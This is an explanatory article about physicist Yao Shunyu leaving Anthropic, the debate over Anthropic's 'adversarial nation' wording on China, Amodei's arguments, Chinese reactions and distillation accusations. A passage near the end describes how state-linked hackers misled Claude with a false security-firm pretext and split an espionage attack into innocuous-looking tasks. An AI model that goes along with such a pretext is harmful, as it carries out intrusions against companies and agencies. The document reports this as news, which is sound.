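# Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic and the dispute over its language on China

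## What Yao Shunyu wrote, and what Yao has said since

Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇, born in 1997) is a physicist turned AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Until September 2025 Yao worked for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In a blog post of 6 October 2025, *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao attributed about 40% of the decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and singled out a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Researchers often move between the leading AI companies, but few publish a political reason for leaving and estimate how much it contributed. The post started an argument, in Chinese and in English, about how an American AI company should speak of China and what such language means for its staff from China.

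### Two researchers named Yao Shunyu

Yao spent early childhood in Dawukou, a coal town in Ningxia, moved to Shanghai during primary school and later studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao became known for work done as an undergraduate there, and described it in a four-hour Chinese-language interview with the podcaster Zhang Xiaojun, published in May 2026 and available in English as Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, a transcript of machine-made subtitles. Textbook quantum mechanics deals with isolated systems, but real materials exchange energy and matter with their surroundings. Yao and a supervisor, Wang Zhong, found that their hand calculations for such open systems, which treated the material as a ring with no edges, did not match computer results for a material with edges. The hand calculations relied on the standard assumption that a system's states are waves spread through the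 whole material, but in open systems they can pile up at one edge. Physicists call this the non-Hermitian skin effect, and Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) counts about 1,000 citations of Yao and Wang's paper.

Yao then did a doctorate at Stanford on quantum chaos and black holes, but found the field disappointing. Experiments cannot reach the energies that the theories describe, so in Yao's account the opinions of senior people decide which work counts as good. Yao considered moving to quantum computing but judged that it was held back by its hardware, and chose AI, where a researcher can test an idea by training a model. Yao's postdoc at Berkeley officially lasted two weeks.

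At Anthropic, Yao joined a team of about ten people working on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The team wanted to use it for agentic coding, where a model uses tools to write, run and correct software over many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out of that work. 冯 (2026), in *投资人开始堵姚顺宇*, a profile for the investment site PEdaily, says Yao was responsible for the model's framework, but Yao told Zhang that the work was collective and that somebody else would have done it just as well.

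Another well-known AI researcher is also called Yao Shunyu, but the last character of the name is different in Chinese (姚顺雨). The two were in the same year at Tsinghua and are friends. The other Yao studied computer science there, took a doctorate at Princeton and worked at OpenAI before becoming chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, a post that DoNews' *姚顺雨* confirms. ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the essay "The Second Half" are the work of the Tencent researcher, who has no part in this dispute.

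### The October 2025 post

The order of events matters for what follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | Yao joins Anthropic |
| 4 September 2025 | Anthropic tightens its regional restrictions and calls China an adversarial nation |
| 19 September 2025 | Yao resigns |
| 29 September 2025 | Yao joins Google DeepMind |
| 6 October 2025 | Yao publishes the post |
| Early 2026 | Yao records the interview with Zhang, which appears in May |

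Most of the post is not about China. Yao explains the move out of physics and compares AI today with thermodynamics in the seventeenth century, when people worked out useful laws without knowing what heat was. Near the end, Yao gives a numbered list of two reasons for leaving Anthropic.

The first, at "~40%", begins "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made". Yao objects to several statements and singles out one, "the recent public announcement", as the worst. Yao does not date or name that announcement, but the statement of 4 September fits the description. Yao believes that "most of the people at anthropic will disagree with such a statement", and concludes, "I don't think there is a way for me to stay."

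Those two remarks seem slightly at odds, since sympathetic colleagues are usually a reason to stay. Yao's description of Anthropic in the interview may explain this. Yao calls it an unusually top-down company, in which a few founders with technical authority decide and everybody else commits fully. If so, colleagues' private views of a public statement might have made little difference to it. Yao offers no evidence for the belief about colleagues, and with nearly 2,000 people at the company by then, it can only be an impression.

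The second reason accounts for the remaining 60%. Yao calls it "more complicated" and mostly declines to explain it because it involves internal information. Yao also gives another motive, without a percentage. Anthropic had been Yao's only AI job, and Yao did not want knowledge "biased by a specific lab", especially now that core research no longer appears in papers.

Yao's tone towards Anthropic is friendly for a resignation on principle. Yao still calls it "(one of) the best place for physicists" to start in AI, says it was an honour to watch Claude improve, and ends with "it was good with you, but it is better without you".

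The 40% is Yao's own estimate. The other 60% combines several reasons, so the China statements could still be the largest single one. The figure also doesn't show whether Yao would have stayed if Anthropic had not made them. The other reasons may have been enough by themselves, in which case the statements changed only Yao's farewell, or the statements may have been decisive.

Yao could discuss Anthropic's statements about China freely because they were public, but the duty of secrecy Yao mentions in the interview covered much of what else led Yao to leave. Readers therefore learned most about the China statements, which were the smaller part of the decision.

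Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. Tech Buzz China gives the anti-China stance as the reason for the departure and doesn't mention the other 60%. 冯 keeps the percentages but attributes the 40%, in quotation marks, to a fundamental disagreement over values. That phrase is not in Yao's post, and it is broader than the complaint Yao made there, which was about what Anthropic had said about China.

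### What the 2026 interview adds

Some months later Zhang asked why Yao had left so suddenly. The English subtitles are labelled as AI-generated and for reference only, so the substance of the answer is safer to use than its wording.

Yao's post objected to statements by Anthropic. In the interview, as Sozai renders it, Yao disagrees with the anti-China stance of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Yao says Amodei may privately hold any views, but that a chief executive who pushes them to such an extreme is acting emotionally. This complaint concerns what someone may say on a company's behalf, so a person could share it while agreeing with Amodei about the Chinese government.

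The English subtitles are unclear about how much the issue mattered. Yao first calls it a relatively minor reason, then about a minute later a very big one, though not the main one. Asked for a percentage, Yao repeats the 40% and tells Zhang not to take the number too seriously. Yao then makes a comparison with shareholdings that the subtitles garble. Yao probably meant a large shareholder without control, which would fit both the figure and the rest of the answer. "Relatively minor" may just be a poor translation of "secondary". Either way, Yao did not present the China statements as the main cause in 2025 or in 2026.

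Yao says more about the other 60% in the interview. Anthropic had about 700 to 800 employees when Yao arrived and close to 2,000 when Yao left. Yao remembers the early company as a small workshop where people were friends, knew what the others were doing and did not promote themselves. Newcomers' habits then clashed with that culture, and Yao speaks of some chaos in the last months. Yao was particularly irritated by people who spent much of the day discussing grand principles on Slack, the workplace chat program. Yao thinks ideas are easy to come by and the hard part is carrying them out.

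Yao also wanted to learn things Anthropic did not do. Nobody there worked on multimodal generation (producing images, video or sound), and the company put less effort into low-level engineering infrastructure. This matches the motive Yao gave outside the post's numbered list, so it is unclear whether it belongs to the 60%.

Yao also expected a price war over access to models and thought Google was best placed to win it, but has since conceded that this was too pessimistic. Elsewhere in the conversation, Yao calls Anthropic's AI safety strategy naive but does not give this as a reason for resigning.

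Gemini staff approached Yao, who also considered OpenAI and xAI but had doubts about OpenAI's culture. Yao did not leave for a Chinese company, and told Zhang that learning something new had mattered more at the time than leading a project. Yao is also critical of Chinese labs, some of which practise distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Yao calls the crudest form, training directly on text that Claude has generated, bad business ethics and intellectually foolish. Yao considers subtler uses of other companies' models commercially grey but technically interesting.

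### Whether the September statement was the trigger

Anthropic published its statement on 4 September, and Yao resigned fifteen days later. Given the post, it is natural to infer that the statement caused the resignation.

Yao's recollection in the interview does not fit that reading well. Asked how long the decision had taken, Yao says in the Sozai transcript that it took a month or two, then about a month, then a little over a month. A little over a month before 19 September is the middle of August, about three weeks before the statement, and two months before is July. If this recollection is right, Yao was already thinking of leaving when Anthropic called China an adversarial nation, so the statement cannot have prompted Yao to start considering it.

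The September announcement could still have settled Yao's decision to leave. Yao also objected to earlier statements in the post, so the subject may have been on Yao's mind in August, and the September wording may then have ruled out staying. Yao's remark that there was no way to stay seems to fit this explanation, as does the word "especially", which marks the announcement as the worst of a series.

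Yao's recollection may be inaccurate. Yao gave it offhand, around half a year after the event, and revised it twice in one answer. It has also come through machine translation. People seldom know the day they began to think of leaving a job, and vague discontent is easy to backdate. But the error would have to be large for the statement to have started the process, because the whole deliberation would then have fitted into fifteen days, about half the time Yao remembers or less.

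The hiring dates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Yao started at Google DeepMind ten days after resigning and, according to the post, took a week's break in between. In 2024, Yao had not considered DeepMind a serious option because it hired too slowly. This time, Yao talked to several people on the Gemini side before accepting, and those conversations almost certainly began before 19 September, quite possibly before the 4th.

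Yao wrote the post close to the events. Its opening refers to 19 September as "last Friday", so Yao must have drafted at least that part within days of resigning, even though the post was published later. This makes it better evidence than the interview of how strongly Yao felt about the announcement that September. Only the interview covers when Yao's doubts began. The announcement most plausibly hardened a decision that was already under way.

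### Yao's position since the move

At Google DeepMind, Yao works on Gemini, mainly on two problems. One is getting a model to carry out AI research from start to finish, by forming a hypothesis, writing the code, running the experiment, reading the result and trying again. The other is getting a model trained on texts of limited length to work usefully on far longer tasks by choosing what information to keep and what to discard.

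When Google released Gemini 3.8 in September 2026, Yao, according to 冯, called it a small step for the model and a huge leap for recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. At an event in China that month, Yao argued that the hardest part of this is checking that an improvement is real and lasting, and not the result of the system learning to game its scores.

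Investors took an interest in Yao, who on 12 October 2026 denied having plans to raise money in China. Three weeks later, a rumour circulated that Yao was setting up a company to work on recursive self-improvement, valued at two billion dollars. The founders reportedly included a DeepMind veteran, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly been approached. 凤凰网科技's *传姚顺宇筹备20亿美元RSI公司，本人回应来了* (2026) reported that Yao replied on 3 November to the Chinese news outlet The Paper, saying that Yao had not founded a company, still worked for Google DeepMind and did not know where the false report came from. TechWeb's *曝华人AI科学家姚顺宇从谷歌离职创业 本人回应* (2026) repeated the rumour the next day under a headline about Yao leaving Google. Yao has not promised to stay at Google, though, and according to 冯 told an interviewer earlier in the year that the time there would probably not be long.

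## How the departure was received, and the case against Anthropic's language

Few retellings of Yao's post conveyed both what it was about and how much weight he gave each reason. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, said in its headline that Anthropic's stance "triggers" the exit, and its story left out the 40% figure. Yao listed the China statements first, so the headline has some basis, but it presents the smaller part of his decision as the cause.

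Smaller English-language outlets went further. asiabits' newsletter item *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric* calls the "adversarial nation" label "the key reason" and adds a grievance that Yao's post does not mention, Anthropic's ban on subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This changes his complaint, since someone could object to the wording and still accept the ban. *Star AI Researcher Departs Anthropic Over 'Anti-China' Stance* (2025), a rewrite on another site that credits the South China Morning Post, attributes to Yao a quotation about a company "treating your homeland as an adversary" that does not appear in his post. The invented remarks also have him saying he gave the company "years", though he had been there for less than twelve months.

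Some Chinese coverage gave the percentages but left out the subject of the disagreement, while the English coverage did the reverse. DataFunTalk's *From Physics to DeepMind*, an English digest of a Chinese article, attributes the 40% to a "fundamental values clash", much like the profile by 冯. Neither mentions that the disagreement was about China. Editors may have been wary of a political quarrel, or one outlet may have copied another. The DataFunTalk digest also lists Anthropic's heavy workload right after the reasons for leaving, though Yao had mentioned it only to explain why the essay was late.

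Little of what individual readers wrote about the resignation on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Weibo, Hacker News, LessWrong or X is easy to trace now, whether they sympathised with Yao, doubted his account or sided with Anthropic. There is no basis for saying what most engineers in either country thought.

Slightly more evidence survives of how the September statement itself was received. The day after it came out, qrcoderlwq (2025), a user of the Chinese developer forum V2EX, posted the text with a Chinese translation in *大家怎么看待 A 社最新发文* and asked what others made of it. The thread had only about 2,200 views eight months later. A technology blogger on the Chinese portal NetEase called the wording highly confrontational and Anthropic's attitude to China consistently unfriendly. The blogger also considered Claude exceptional at programming and said that many Chinese projects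 used it, openly or quietly. The blogger mainly advised start-ups building AI agents to plan for political as well as technical risk. The blog post also described the majority-ownership rule, which concerns ownership by companies, as covering firms controlled by Chinese investors or "personnel", so at least one reader took the rule to be partly about people.

### A country as an opponent

The most basic objection to the language, which is close to that misreading, is that it attributes one hostile purpose to people who share no purpose. The statement referred to "adversarial nations like China". A nation of 1.4 billion people includes its government, but also companies that compete with one another, researchers who publish their work for anyone to use, and the families of some of Anthropic's own staff.

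*Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by an AI safety researcher who signs as Oly, makes the point in detail. It criticizes an August 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that "China" had tried to preserve its access to advanced chips by smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in a domestic industry. Oly objects that smugglers, companies and ministries did different things for different reasons, and no single actor did all three. Competition for chips doesn't follow national borders very well either. Google loses more when Microsoft gets scarce chips than when Alibaba does, because Google and Microsoft sell to the same customers. Oly worries that national labels are emotionally loaded, so using them as shorthand encourages readers to think in terms of us and them.

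Commenters under the essay reasonably replied that people who say "the US" or "China" in this context know that companies are not part of the government. They mean that a company pays taxes in one country, obeys its laws and gives it assets that the country could deny to a rival in a conflict. Governments also participate directly, as export controls and chip subsidies show. But one commenter who defended the importance of governments conceded part of Oly's case, agreeing that English-speaking readers can imagine the internal arguments behind an American policy but are much less likely to imagine those behind a Chinese one.

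Anthropic's defenders can add that its statement went on to discuss companies under the control of authoritarian regimes and the legal demands on them, so its concern was with state power. That is a fair reading of the whole text, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote "nations" rather than "governments". The translation on V2EX, 敌对国家, made things worse in one respect, because 敌对 means "hostile" and Chinese officials use it in the stock phrase "hostile forces". It also helped a little, because 国家 can mean either a country or a state and so leans slightly more towards the government than "nation" does. The objection to the word is strong, but it is a weak argument against the policy, which Anthropic could have announced in the same terms without that word.

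### Who speaks for the staff

When a company calls a country an adversary, it speaks for all its employees. Yao believed that most colleagues disagreed with the description, but still felt unable to stay. Employees can argue against a product decision internally and lose, but those who object to a public description of their own country must either contradict their employer or stay silent, which friends and relatives at home will probably take as agreement. Anthropic could have announced its sales rule by stating only which customers it would turn away.

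However, chief executives do speak for their companies on political questions, and no company could hold a vote on every sentence. People who join Anthropic today can also be expected to know what Dario Amodei thinks. That last argument is weaker for Yao, who joined in October 2024, because Amodei's essay setting out two scenarios for competition with China, which critics still cite, appeared in January 2025.

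A related complaint is that a technology company has no business in foreign policy. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) made this complaint after Anthropic published a paper on competition with China that May. In it, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten chip controls, restrict Chinese labs' access to American models, penalise distillation and promote American AI abroad. The newspaper, which belongs to China's science ministry, called this advisory role "clearly outside its lane". The objection is unconvincing because chips and distillation affect Anthropic's business directly, and it would be odd for a lab to keep quiet if it expects its technology to alter the balance of power. Yao made a narrower and better complaint in the 2026 interview, about how far a chief executive had pushed a personal opinion.

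### Whether the language feeds a race

The most important criticism is that hostile language makes AI more dangerous. If each side expects the other to use advanced AI against it, each has a reason to hurry and cut back on testing, and neither wants to share what it learns about safety.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, made much of this case in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to the May 2026 paper. The paper describes two futures for 2028. In one, the US has a commanding lead; in the other, China is level with the US and authoritarian AI is ascendant. Ding, a churchgoer who grew up evangelical, compares this to religious dogma. One objection is that the paper presents a false choice. Ding also worries about AI surveillance, but he sees a large gap between China keeping pace in AI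 and repression taking hold around the world. Americans once assumed that the internet would spread democracy, and Ding thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake in reverse. The two countries' technologies also aren't separate. Perplexity, an American AI search company, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and used to offer a DeepSeek model further trained to remove its censorship.

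Ding also disputes the timetable. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mostly through communications and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. If AI spreads at anything like that pace, export controls give China years to build its own chip industry, and the case for an emergency weakens. Ding adds that China is slow to adopt technology it already has, with its businesses using cloud computing at about half the American rate.

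In a comment under the essay, a reader gives the best answer, rightly pointing out that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI improving very fast, including by speeding up its own development. Ding jokes that transformative AI is "always two years away from being two years away", but a year of rapid progress has made the joke less convincing. The argument about adoption is stronger, since armies and firms can be slow to absorb even a very capable system. However, it relies on history, and AI that can do much of the work of its own adoption might not follow the same pattern.

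Anthropic's paper argues that a neck-and-neck race discourages responsible development, so a clear American lead would allow more caution. It also says Anthropic wants to engage with China on AI safety. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will undermine that engagement, especially if governments come to rely on checks built into chips to verify what others are doing. Ding allows that the controls may be justified anyway, and mainly wants Anthropic to acknowledge the tradeoff. Ding also cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams compete to build AI without knowing one another's progress. In that model, an extra team increases the risk when capability is low but reduces it when capability is higher. This counts against both Anthropic's confidence that a lead is safer and critics' assumption that any tightening of the race is harmful.

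China does have people for Anthropic or Washington to talk to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a Chinese AI safety association, CnAISDA, that links existing institutions and represents the country abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They say credibly that the government supports the association, though its relationship with the government is unclear. Still, most of Ding's argument concerns chip controls. Rival governments have negotiated while using much harsher language about each other than Anthropic's, and nobody has shown that a company's choice of adjective has reduced cooperation on safety between the two countries.

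### Yao's alternative to leading

Yao separately disagrees with Anthropic's plan, which is meant to justify a safety-minded company building frontier models. In Sozai's rendering of the interview, Yao says the plan is that Anthropic must have the best model, because only then will others listen when it promotes its safety policies. Yao calls this "very naive". Yao thinks it more likely that many organisations will have excellent models and none will be able to stop the rest, so a lab that halted its own work would only lose influence, and its rules would bind only itself.

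Yao would instead look for a self-enforcing arrangement, such as the one he sees with nuclear weapons, where several countries can destroy one another and the balance among them keeps the peace. Yao does not link this to the September statement, but the two are consistent. If no one can keep a lasting lead, safety will depend on restraint by all the leading powers, including China, and it makes little sense to begin by naming one of them as the enemy.

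Anthropic's plan is less naive if it aims for influence rather than control. A leading lab can show that a safety practice is affordable, and customers or regulators can then demand it of others. A temporary lead might also buy time. Yao's analogy also has problems. Deterrence works when a weapon's owner can aim it, but *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* points out that nobody can yet reliably make an advanced AI system do what its makers intend. Used aggressively, such a system would be more like a biological weapon, which can harm the side that releases it. Nuclear stability has also depended on treaties, inspections and export controls, which helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Yao offered the comparison tentatively, and it is better as an argument against relying on one company than as a plan for AI.

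### How Chinese opinion has moved

In early 2026, some Chinese commentators still spoke well of Anthropic. On 23 February, the company accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. The same day, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it drop its limits on military use of Claude. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, records accusations of hypocrisy over distillation but also sympathy for "idealists like Anthropic", caught between commerce and ethics.

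By late summer the tone in prominent outlets was harsher. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social-media account of China's state broadcaster, published an article titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Two weeks later an engineer made a much more personal attack.

Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. On 13 September Liu published a long blog post, mostly about the sadness of watching AI catch up with a skill that had taken years to perfect. Liu expected AI to write kernels just as well within six months or a year, and saw no point in refusing to help, because other companies would build the same thing anyway. Liu thought the future would be either communism or the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few corporations control almost everything. Liu also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most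 advanced AI would be, "to put it dramatically", as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Liu then wrote in a follow-up that the post was not meant as an attack on Anthropic and that the opinions were personal. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2026) calls the comparison "obviously abhorrent" when applied to anyone not guilty of crimes against humanity, let alone to Amodei, whose mother is Jewish. Zhang adds that Liu probably thought the comparison was a fair answer to Amodei's own sweeping accusations against the Chinese system.

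Sympathetic articles appeared in the technology outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and in the state-owned Yicai. Irene Zhang found that comments on Zhihu, on the social network Xiaohongshu and under the post were overwhelmingly supportive, with some users calling Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". DeepSeek did not endorse the post, and by 18 September it had not asked Liu to remove it. People who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers, but the response was far larger and angrier than the V2EX thread of a year before, and it came from the group that Irene Zhang regards as closest to American AI researchers. The essay argues that many of them grew up believing that they and their American counterparts wanted the same things, and are now concluding that the Americans are simply anti-Chinese.

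Irene Zhang thinks this conclusion underrates how sincere the Americans are. On the sidelines of a conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's thinking to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. In Zhang's account, Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarianism and expects AI to multiply national power, so he wants democracies to stay ahead. The attendee was baffled and could hardly believe there was nothing more to it. According to the essay, political analysts in Beijing look for the real motive in balance sheets and polls and miss the conviction. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) shows a little of this tendency. It presents Anthropic's appeal in June for labs to slow down or pause alongside reports that the company had filed, days earlier, to sell shares at a valuation near one trillion dollars. Ding, who disagrees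 with Anthropic's arguments, has also written that Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy, as the introduction to Marianne Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* mentions.

Yao is an exception to this pattern, having called Amodei's stance emotional after a year inside Anthropic and not attributed it to commercial calculation. Proof of sincerity would do little to reassure Liu, who fears one company controlling the most advanced AI. A company that sincerely believes its side must win has, if anything, more reason to keep that control than one that only wants to sell software. Liu gave this fear as a reason for staying at DeepSeek and helping it build powerful models. This is one engineer's account, but it is the most direct evidence so far that hostility between the two sides can intensify the race.

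## Anthropic's case for its language and its rules

Anthropic used the phrase "adversarial nations" without defending it, in a short announcement about who may buy Claude. The company did argue for a sales rule in that announcement, and Dario Amodei argues at greater length in his essays that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous.

### The argument of the September statement

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) begins by describing how companies from China and some other places that Anthropic already refused to serve were still using Claude through subsidiaries registered abroad.

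Anthropic then says that companies under the control of an authoritarian state can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It does not name a statute, but the obvious candidate is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anthropic claims only that the state could issue such an order, and gives no example of a customer that had received one.

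Such companies would find it hard to resist government pressure, in Anthropic's words, "regardless of where they operate or of the personal preferences of the individuals" who work there. This is the most considerate part of the statement, because it accuses nobody of bad intentions. An engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore may dislike the Chinese government and still be unable to refuse it. But this reasoning also means that good intentions can't clear anyone of suspicion, which becomes awkward when people apply it to a lab's own employees.

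Anthropic feared that Chinese-owned firms could use Claude to build things that end up serving military and intelligence agencies. It also feared that they could distill Claude and then compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those companies, so the second fear is partly commercial.

The argument is weak at the step about compulsion. American law also lets the government order American companies to hand over data for intelligence purposes, and nobody concludes from that alone that they are unsafe customers. The argument also needs the premise that the Chinese government would use what it obtained against the United States and its allies, with no independent court to stop it. Anthropic mostly supplied that premise with the words "adversarial" and "authoritarian". The argument therefore depended on the idea of an adversary,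 which the statement did little to support.

### Whom the rule covers

The new rule bars organisations whose ownership puts them under control from a place where Anthropic does not sell. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such places.

If an internet company in Hangzhou owns 80% of a games studio in Singapore, the studio loses access to Claude, even if all its staff are Singaporean and it does no business in China. If the studio in turn owns 70% of an animation firm in Berlin, the Hangzhou company's indirect share of that firm is 80% of 70%, or 56%, so the Berlin firm loses access too. If the studio owned only 60% of the Berlin firm, the indirect share would be 48%, just under the 50% threshold, though the Hangzhou company could still outvote the other shareholders at each level. Anthropic does not explain how it counts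 indirect stakes, but the wider control test would presumably exclude the Berlin firm anyway.

Another Singapore start-up might be 70% owned by its two founders, Chinese citizens living there, with 20% held by a Chinese technology company and 10% by a Californian fund. It would pass the 50% test, which is based on ownership by companies, not the nationality of individual shareholders. It could keep using Claude unless the Chinese company had special rights that amounted to control. Its access would be less certain if the founders lived in Shanghai. A Chinese engineer at a British bank can use Claude at work like anyone else there.

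According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud services, and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, a figure repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also expected competitors to pick up some of the business. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but a company that only wanted to look patriotic could have found a cheaper way.

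### Why Amodei wants democracies ahead

Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024, the month Yao joined Anthropic. It is mainly about the good AI could do, but Amodei later said it also discussed how authoritarian governments might use AI to repress their citizens in ways that would be very hard to undo. The physicist Tegmark notes that Amodei uses the term "entente" for the strategy of keeping democracies ahead.

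Three months later, Amodei made the argument about chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and Amodei thought China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If export controls kept the chips from China, the United States and its allies would lead for a while, and that lead might become lasting because AI can help to build better AI.

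In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei explains why an autocracy winning would be bad. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits", Amodei writes, describing drone armies, software that lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda tailored to each person over years. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors to worry about, because China is second in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come next, and Amodei also includes AI companies.

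Amodei's argument in the same essay also applies to Yao's hope for a balance like the nuclear one. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against very powerful AI, which might locate submarines, or win by persuasion without ever creating a clear moment to retaliate. Even a stable balance could leave each power free to repress its own people indefinitely, in which case it would protect outsiders but not Chinese citizens. This is a serious objection to Yao's alternative, but it also creates a problem for Amodei. A democratic lead would help people in China only if the leading democracies could do something about repression there. Amodei says they could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but he doesn't say how.

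### The Chinese state and Chinese people

Amodei distinguished DeepSeek's staff from the Chinese government even before the September statement. In his DeepSeek essay, he writes, "I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries", and calls its staff "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". His concern is that they are "beholden to an authoritarian government". He adds in a footnote that China should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI, and that the aim is only to prevent military dominance.

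A year later Amodei wrote, "I am not singling out China out of animus to them in particular", and argued that Chinese people were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. He added, "I greatly admire and respect the Chinese people", and expressed support for dissidents. This barely accounts for a Chinese researcher who is neither a dissident nor an official and who feels some loyalty to the country as it is. Amodei also switches between "China" and "the CCP" without much care. Still, nobody who has read both essays could fairly say that he regards Chinese people as enemies.

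Anthropic's September wording, which called China as a whole an adversary, is harder to excuse because Amodei had declined to use that word for a Chinese AI company eight months earlier.

### Washington's vocabulary, and that of other labs

Anthropic's phrase resembles the American legal term "foreign adversary". The US federal regulation *Determination of foreign adversaries*, published on the government's eCFR site, lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro". The Commerce Department uses the list to police technology entering the American market. Its powers cover suppliers "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a foreign adversary, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Anthropic's ownership test is similar, but applies to customers instead of suppliers.

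American officials of both parties call China an adversary, as Anthropic's defenders can reasonably point out, so Anthropic did not invent the idea. But the legal category is narrower than it sounds. It covers "foreign governments or foreign non-government persons" and applies "solely for the purposes of" particular orders and rules. Its Venezuelan entry names a politician rather than the country, so officials could distinguish a ruler from a nation even in a sanctions-style list. Anthropic used the word "nations" and did not cite the list.

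OpenAI has been at least as blunt about China as Anthropic. In July 2024 it cut off access to its API from China, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the future of AI as a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian version. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", which is harsher than anything Amodei wrote about the company in his essay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has tended to discuss China as a technical competitor. In January 2026 he said that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese labs had yet to show they could make their own breakthroughs.

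Yao moved to Google, which doesn't offer its Gemini models in mainland China either, though its situation is different because China has blocked most Google services for years. If Semafor is right that Anthropic was the first American AI company to impose a majority-ownership rule, Google had no equivalent when Yao arrived. The move makes most sense as an objection to what Anthropic said, which is how Yao described it.

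### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, within about two weeks of the statement, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes it "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded with a few. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

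The announcement does not give the evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, so readers have to trust Anthropic on that. If the attribution is right, the campaign is the best support for the word "adversarial", because part of the Chinese government used Anthropic's own product against the interests of the United States or others, though governments do spy on one another. The campaign gives little support to the ownership rule, because Anthropic mentions no subsidiaries in its account and a clause about shareholders would not deter spies who lie about who they are.

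### Distillation

Anthropic published evidence for the rule itself in February 2026. Its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

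Anthropic's later accusations involved larger numbers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen lab. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, that one Alibaba operation accounted for 151 million exchanges, and that the methods included using stolen credit cards.

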